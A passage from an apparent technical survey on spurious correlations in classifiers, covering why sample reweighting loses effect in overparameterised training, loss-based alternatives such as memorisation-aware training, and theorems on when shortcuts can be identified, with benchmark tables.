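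LfF's weights become nearly equal even before the theorem applies. Each sample's weight is W = CE_B/(CE_B + CE_D), which approaches 1 as the debiased network's loss CE_D goes to zero, unless the biased network's loss CE_B goes to zero too. In the earlier Colored MNIST example, the red seven had 16 times the weight of the red zero. If the debiased network reaches a loss of 0.001 on both images and the biased network doesn't change, the ratio falls to 1.02. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues trained a weighting model together with a classifier, the learned weights at first favoured samples with small margins and then gradually became equal.

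### Early stopping and strong regularisation

LfF and JTT can still beat ERM if training stops before the weights lose their effect, or if regularisation prevents the network from fitting every sample. Early stopping also matters for finding the misclassified samples to upweight. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) points out that engineers can't apply methods like JTT to a model that already fits every training sample unless they have its earlier checkpoints.

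An ℓ₂ penalty adds (μ/2)·‖θ‖² to the loss, which makes the solution depend on the sample weights. In the two-image example with μ = 1, the final output for the new landbird is +0.18 under equal weights and −0.05 when the training landbird has a weight of 0.9, so upweighting now corrects the error permanently. However, the model fits the training data less well, and the output for the training waterbird drops from 1 to 0.22. With μ = 0.01, the model fits both training images almost perfectly, but the output for the new landbird is +0.32 despite the upweighting.

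Zhai and colleagues prove a general version of this result for very wide networks with squared loss. If a regularised, weighted network reaches a training loss below ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times √ε. Regularisation can therefore preserve the effect of the weights only if it is strong enough to worsen the training fit. In their MNIST demonstration, all three methods reached the same solution at a regularisation strength of μ = 0.1, but not at μ = 10, where the training loss stayed above zero.

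Liu and colleagues' JTT experiment on Waterbirds falls well outside the theorem's conditions, because their ℓ₂ penalty was too strong for the network to fit all the training images. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, JTT lost about ten points. ERM, which does not upweight any examples, lost almost as much, so most of JTT's drop must have a cause other than its weights losing their effect.

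The effect of the weights also depends on the type of regularisation. Byrd and Lipton found that an ℓ₂ penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, partly restored the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Xu and colleagues explain that dropout doesn't stop the parameters from growing. They also caution that strengthening the effect of the weights may not improve test accuracy. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) confirms that the effect fades with more epochs and that an ℓ₂ penalty restores some of it.

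Byrd and Lipton object to relying on regularisation to keep upweighting effective. Engineers choose weights to reflect how much each sample should count, but the weights' actual effect then depends on the strength of the regularisation penalty, and there is no rule for setting that strength.

### Zero weights and small models

Removing a sample does change the solution. If the two-image model trains only on the landbird, it converges to (1/21, −2/21, −4/21). It then classifies the new landbird correctly and the waterbird on water incorrectly, so it has learned the shortcut in reverse. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to sample selection. CVaR DRO also gives most samples zero weight at each step, but it keeps changing which ones. If a linear model trained this way with squared loss eventually fits every sample, it still ends at the ERM solution.

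Weights also keep their effect when the model is too small to fit everything, as often happens when engineers retrain only the last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse this case for two normally distributed classes and squared loss. Let π be the share of the rare class and δ the number of features divided by the number of samples. The weight on the rare class that makes both error rates equal is

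ρ = r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ), where r = (1 − π)/π.

The usual weight is r, the ratio of class sizes, which is correct only if samples far outnumber features. For π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. If δ is above 2π, no finite weight can balance the errors.

Their formulas also allow a comparison with discarding samples from the common class. With the same π and δ, and class means four standard deviations apart, the error rates are:

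| Training | Error on rare class | Error on common class |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Optimal weight | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Common class reduced to the size of the rare one | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Discarding samples balances the errors but hardly helps the rare class, because the model has much less data to learn from. On CelebA photographs, too, Stromberg and colleagues found that the rare class needed a larger weight when there were fewer samples per feature.

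### Changing the loss instead of the weights

In classification, a weight loses its effect because, under cross-entropy, it only adds a fixed amount to the margin a sample needs, which matters less as margins grow. A loss that falls more slowly with margin avoids this. If the loss at large margins is 1/m, a weight w gives w/m = 1/(m/w), so a sample with a weight of 100 always needs 100 times the margin to reach the same loss as an unweighted one. When Zhai and colleagues trained their MNIST model with such a loss, the weighted and unweighted directions ended up more than 0.22 apart and were still moving apart.

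Another option is to change the scores inside the cross-entropy. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, combine three corrections in one loss:

ℓ = ω · ln(1 + e^(ι − Δ·m)).

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι shifts the score and Δ multiplies it, and each can differ between classes or groups. They prove that for linear models on separable data, only Δ affects the final direction. At large margins the loss is about ω·e^ι·e^(−Δm), so a shift of ι is equivalent to a weight of e^ι, and its effect fades in the same way. Setting Δ = ½ for the rare class permanently doubles the margin its samples need.

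Early in training, when all outputs are near zero, multiplying the rare class's score by Δ = ½ also halves that class's gradient, as if its samples had half the weight. Kini and colleagues therefore use a shift to help at the start of training and a multiplier for the later stages.

### Memorisation-aware training

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) uses a shift that varies from sample to sample. It starts from the problem in the two-image example, where the model memorises the branch and training no longer pushes it to rely on the bird. In the paper's simulations, 90% of samples were bias-aligned and the spurious feature was five times as strong as the core feature. ERM first learned the shortcut and later switched to the core feature when samples had no unique details. When they did have such details, ERM memorised the conflicting samples and kept the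 shortcut.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a related finding in trained networks, where a small set of neurons strongly affected training accuracy on minority groups but had little effect on the majority.

Memorisation-aware training (MAT) detects this by using predictions from a model that did not train on the sample in question. It takes them from cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which trains two deliberately biased networks on random halves of the data and lets each predict the other half. MAT then trains the main network with cross-entropy on

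softmax(f(x) + ln p̄(x)),

where f(x) is the list of the network's scores and p̄(x) contains a corrected probability for each label:

p̄(y | x) = Σ over y′ of P(y | y′) · p_held-out(y′ | x).

The factor P(y | y′) estimates how often the true label is y when the held-out prediction is y′. If the held-out predictions for Waterbirds follow the background exactly, p̄ gives the true label frequencies for each background, and the shift is the same as in logit correction. MAT also prevents its biased predictions from coming from memorised samples.

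The table gives worst-group accuracy as reported by Bayat and colleagues, who copied the JTT results from earlier work.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 66.4 | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 |
| XRM, then group DRO | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| MAT | None | 88.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 | 68.1 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 64.3 |
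| MAT | Validation | 88.1 | 90.5 | 74.6 | 74.0 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 86.5 | 88.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

MAT does better than JTT on all four datasets, even without group labels for validation. It beats the well-tuned ERM of Idrissi and colleagues, which also used group labels for validation, by 2.6 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA.

The most informative comparison is between MAT and XRM followed by group DRO, because both use the same held-out predictions, but MAT uses them to shift scores while group DRO uses them to weight losses. Without group labels, the two are within a point of each other on three datasets, and MAT is four points worse on CivilComments. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the held-out predictions, and little from shifting scores instead of weighting losses.

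Bayat and colleagues argue that shifts are more robust than weights because they change where training ends, and they show this for a small linear classifier. But their shift grows in proportion to the length of the parameter vector, while the shift in MAT's loss stays fixed. Kini and colleagues' analysis implies that a fixed shift loses its effect just as a weight does. On Waterbirds, the shift of 4.13 for a land background would end up equivalent to a weight of about 62. MAT also uses early stopping, so its results don't show whether the advantage would last through longer training.

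Later methods develop both the score shifts and the treatment of memorisation. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) trains a classifier to predict groups, with shifts based on how common each group is, then sums over the groups that share a label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) trains a second network to choose a shift for each sample from its behaviour during training. *FairDropout* (2025) addresses memorisation without shifting the scores, building on a technique earlier work used for label noise, which locates the neurons that memorise particular samples.

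## Can errors alone tell a shortcut from the intended feature?

Lasting weights help only if they go to the right samples. LfF, JTT and EIIL all use a biased model's errors to decide which feature is the shortcut. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and labels alone can't identify the shortcut, because the data always fit a second explanation equally well, one in which a spurious attribute is a core feature.

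### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose that every image has one of two shapes, one of two colours and one of two labels. The shape agrees with the label in 75% of images and the colour in 85%. Lin and colleagues describe two ways in which such data could arise, each with two equally large environments:

- The shape determines the label, except for 25% random errors. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in the first environment and 90% in the second.
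- The colour determines the label, except for 15% random errors. The shape matches the label in 80% of images in the first environment and 70% in the second.

The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

| Core feature | Environment | Both agree | Only shape agrees | Only colour agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | First | 60.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Shape | Second | 67.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
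| Colour | First | 68.0% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| Colour | Second | 59.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% | 4.5% |
| Either | Mixed | 63.75% | 11.25% | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Someone who knows which environment each image came from can tell the two explanations apart, because only the core feature agrees with the label equally often in both environments. Once the images are mixed, the numbers are the same under both explanations, so collecting more images of the same kind doesn't help.

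A network that classifies by colour gets 15% of the images wrong. If shape is the core feature, these images are bias-conflicting samples, but if colour is the core feature, they are mislabelled. Upweighting them teaches the network to use shape, which is the core feature in the first case and the shortcut in the second. The losses and gradients are the same in both cases.

### Exchanging shape and colour

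Lin and colleagues tested this on a two-label version of Colored MNIST, where the core feature is shape, and on a new dataset where it is colour. In both test sets, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
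| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the core feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Among the methods without environment labels, EIIL is the best on the first dataset and the worst on the second, while ERM is the worst on the first and the best on the second. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, does well on both. LfF's results are close to ERM's, although it did much better on the ten-digit version. Label noise may partly explain this, since a quarter of the labels in this comparison disagree with the shape.

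No compromise between the two features does well on both tests. Suppose that a classifier follows shape and colour when they agree, and follows the shape in a fraction s of the cases where they disagree. Its expected accuracy is

10% + 65% · s if shape is the core feature, and

85% − 75% · s if colour is.

Accuracy can't be above 45% on both tests. EIIL's 67.2% on the first test corresponds to s = 0.88, which predicts 19.0% on the second, close to the measured 17.8%. The same calculation predicts second-test accuracies of 79.8% for ERM and 72.1% for LfF.

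### The general theorem

The theorem also applies to non-binary features. It assumes that the core features are the direct causes of the label, which also depends on independent random noise. The input combines core and spurious features without losing information, and the data mix several environments without recording which sample came from which. The only other assumption is a mild condition on the joint distribution of the label and the spurious features. Under these assumptions, some other process generates exactly the same inputs and labels, with at least one spurious feature among the causes of the label.

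The proof uses the fact that a joint probability can be factored in any order:

P(core) · P(label | core) · P(spurious | core, label) = P(spurious) · P(label | spurious) · P(core | spurious, label).

The right-hand side describes how to generate the data in reverse order. For the coloured digits, we first draw a colour, then a label given the colour, then a shape given both. Each step can be written as a fixed rule that uses a random number. For example, if the colour is 1, we can draw a number between 0 and 1 and set the label to 0 if the number is at most 0.15, and to 1 otherwise. If there are several core features, the proof exchanges only one of them for the spurious features.

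The theorem holds even when only one explanation is plausible. Anyone who knows that the Waterbirds labels come from the species can rule out the background as their cause. But the images and labels don't contain that knowledge, so engineers have to supply it or choose a method that assumes it.

### What the methods assume instead

Lin and colleagues point out that LfF, JTT and EIIL rely on the extra assumption that the first model depends heavily on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues had already noted this about EIIL, and they found that an ERM model happens to learn the colour on the coloured digits. When the assumption holds, errors can be more useful than environment labels. In Creager and colleagues' experiments, IRM did better with the environments that EIIL inferred than with those supplied with the dataset, where the relationship between colour and label varies less from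 one environment to another.

Newer methods still make this assumption. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) extracts less biased subnetworks from an ordinary trained network. When labels for the spurious attribute are missing, it trains a second network on CelebA for one epoch and uses that network's predictions in place of the labels.

The assumption often holds on the common benchmarks, but Qiu and colleagues found that it fails when a network learns both features together. It also fails when the network learns the intended feature first, as with the coloured digits when colour is the core feature. The earlier examples of benign bias caused less trouble because the easy feature predicted the label perfectly, which left hardly any errors to upweight.

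Lin and colleagues also varied the strength of the two features in artificial data, where both were numbers with the same amount of noise. The table gives the lowest accuracy across four test sets and is ordered by how much more often the shortcut agrees with the label than the core feature does.

| Shortcut agrees (average) | Core feature agrees | ERM | EIIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 57.3 | 16.8 |
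| 90% | 90% | 42.0 | 46.7 |
| 85% | 80% | 25.8 | 49.2 |
| 95% | 90% | 23.4 | 53.8 |
| 90% | 80% | 15.1 | 56.4 |
| 95% | 80% | 7.6 | 59.4 |

EIIL improves steadily as the shortcut becomes more predictive relative to the core feature, while ERM gets worse. In the first row, where the core feature is the better predictor, EIIL does much worse than ERM. Its reference model probably relies mostly on the core feature there, so the inferred environments would make that feature look unreliable.

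### Time, place and other records

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, replaces the assumption with auxiliary information Z, such as the time or place at which each sample was recorded. It divides the samples into environments using only Z, and trains a classifier to minimise

average loss + λ · Σₖ [Rₖ(shared classifier) − Rₖ(classifier fitted to environment k)],

where Rₖ is the part of the average loss that comes from environment k. The penalty is positive if a feature's relation to the label differs between environments, because separate classifiers then fit better than a shared one. ZIN looks for the division that makes the penalty largest.

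Suppose that shape is the core feature in the two-environment example, and that the date of each image reveals its environment. The best possible classifiers then have these values:

| Features used | Average loss | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.423 | 0.0100 |
| Both | 0.354 | 0.0085 |

Without the penalty, using both features is best. When λ is above about 24, using shape alone gives the lowest total. If colour is the core feature instead, using colour alone gives the lowest total at the same λ.

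Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds exactly the core features, for a suitable λ, if Z meets two conditions:

1. Once the core features are known, no division based on Z gives any further information about the label.
2. For every spurious feature, some division based on Z changes its relation to the label.

The proof also assumes that the classifier is flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding a feature can't reduce the penalty for a spurious one to zero. Under similar assumptions, both conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, ZIN drops a core feature, and if the second fails, it keeps a spurious one. These results cover choosing from a list of known features, with an extension to linear mixtures, but not features that a deep network learns from photographs.

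In one experiment, each sample had two map coordinates, and the strength of the shortcut changed only along the second. ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 77.2% when it used the second coordinate. Using the first coordinate violates condition 2, and accuracy was then 16.8%. Dividing the samples by their inputs and labels violates condition 1, and accuracy was then 58.9%. A division that depends on the label can put each label in its own environment, which makes even the core feature appear to change. Lin and colleagues show that the same objection applies to EIIL, which assigns each training sample to an environment individually.

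Choosing Z therefore takes some knowledge of how the data arose. For classifying land cover from satellite data, using location as Z gave 66.1% accuracy in Africa, which was not in the training data, while using climate gave 62.5%. Climate violates condition 1 because it gives direct information about what grows in a place. For recognising smiles in a version of CelebA where smiling correlates with gender, worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% with one other facial attribute as Z to 67.3% with seven. One of the seven was high cheekbones, which annotators may mark more often on smiling faces, so this choice may not meet condition 1 exactly either.

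Metadata can also be uninformative. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bird photographs from Spain and Portugal, which may show nearly the same mixture of species, while photographs from Iceland would differ. The paper uses metadata to choose which new samples to label. Standard methods label images on which the model is uncertain, but a model that relies on the background can be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, so that image may never be labelled. The paper's method averages the uncertainty over each source, such as a country or camera, and labels samples from the most uncertain sources. This improved worst-group accuracy over the standard methods.

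A few group labels can also resolve the ambiguity, because they specify which biases to address, as *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes. In the coloured-digit example, an engineer with group labels based on colour would prefer the model that works for both colours, which rules out colour as the intended feature. When Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer of a network, the improvement was largest with only a small amount of group-balanced data.

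### Can the inputs supply the missing information?

In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) look for a substitute for Z within the inputs. Their method, TIVA, searches for features that are independent of the label and uses them to divide the data. For example, if the two environments of coloured digits differed in brightness, brightness would be unrelated to the label but would indicate where the colour is more reliable.

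Tan and colleagues prove that a feature independent of the label meets ZIN's first condition if the statistical independences in the data match the causal structure exactly. The second condition still has to hold, so the inputs must contain label-independent features that are related to every spurious feature. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it adds assumptions. If the inputs contained only shape and colour, TIVA would have no label-independent feature to use.

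The table compares the methods on three real datasets. The house-price models were trained on houses built up to 1950 and tested on later ones. Lower is better in the last column.

| Method | Smiling, worst-case accuracy | Land cover in Africa, accuracy | House prices, worst-case squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6 | 58.3 | 0.67 |
| LfF | 44.4 | 61.7 | – |
| EIIL | 50.5 | 64.8 | 1.39 |
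| ZIN, with auxiliary information | 67.3 | 66.1 | 0.48 |
| TIVA | 60.3 | 68.3 | 0.43 |

TIVA beats ZIN on two of the three datasets without anyone choosing the auxiliary information. A second version of TIVA, which selects features instead of learning them, scored only 45.7% on the photographs, so finding suitable features in images may be difficult.

Another proposal restricts the possible explanations. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) extend the impossibility result to graphs, such as molecules. They assume that the spurious part's relation to the label varies between environments, and that either the core or the spurious part is consistently the more strongly related to the label. They say this resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but both explanations of the coloured digits meet these assumptions.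 Colour is more strongly related to the label in both environments, whether it is the spurious feature or the core one. The assumptions alone therefore can't separate the two explanations, and the proof of their method, GALA, depends on further conditions. These include a condition on how the spurious parts differ between the graphs a first model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, and the requirement that the size of the core part is known.

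GALA worked well in experiments with both kinds of data. When the core part had a strength of 0.8 and the spurious part 0.6, it scored 84.3%, compared with 77.3% for ERM. When the strengths were 0.7 and 0.9, it scored 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM. However, no two of the four artificial datasets were the same except for having the core and spurious parts swapped, so the experiment didn't test the case that the theorem rules out.

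### When the biased model or the environments are not enough

Even a first model that follows only shortcuts may not reveal all of them. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) analyses data with two spurious features that are independent once the label is known. If one agrees with the label in 90% of samples and the other in 80%, EIIL's split follows the stronger feature, which is then always right in one group and always wrong in the other. The weaker feature is right 80% of the time in both groups, so it looks as stable as a core feature, and the final classifier keeps using it.

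They also prove that this kind of training can remove the shortcut only if the groups have equal label proportions. On MultiNLI, the ratio between two of the labels was 2.87 in one EIIL group and 0.17 in the other. Their remedy divides the samples more finely by the first model's predictions, until those predictions are unrelated to the label within each group, and then balances the labels. This consistently did better than EIIL, but still needs a first model that follows the shortcuts.

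True environment labels have limits too. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear model with normally distributed data, where γ measures how much the spurious features differ between environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the core features. In one setting, the number of samples needed per environment grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones, as long as every spurious feature varies among them.

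Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data do identify the core feature, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. An exhaustive search finds it with a moderate number of samples, but any efficient algorithm that did the same would also solve a problem they assume to be computationally hard. These are worst cases and depend on that assumption, so they don't show that finding the core feature in benchmarks such as Waterbirds takes impractical computation.
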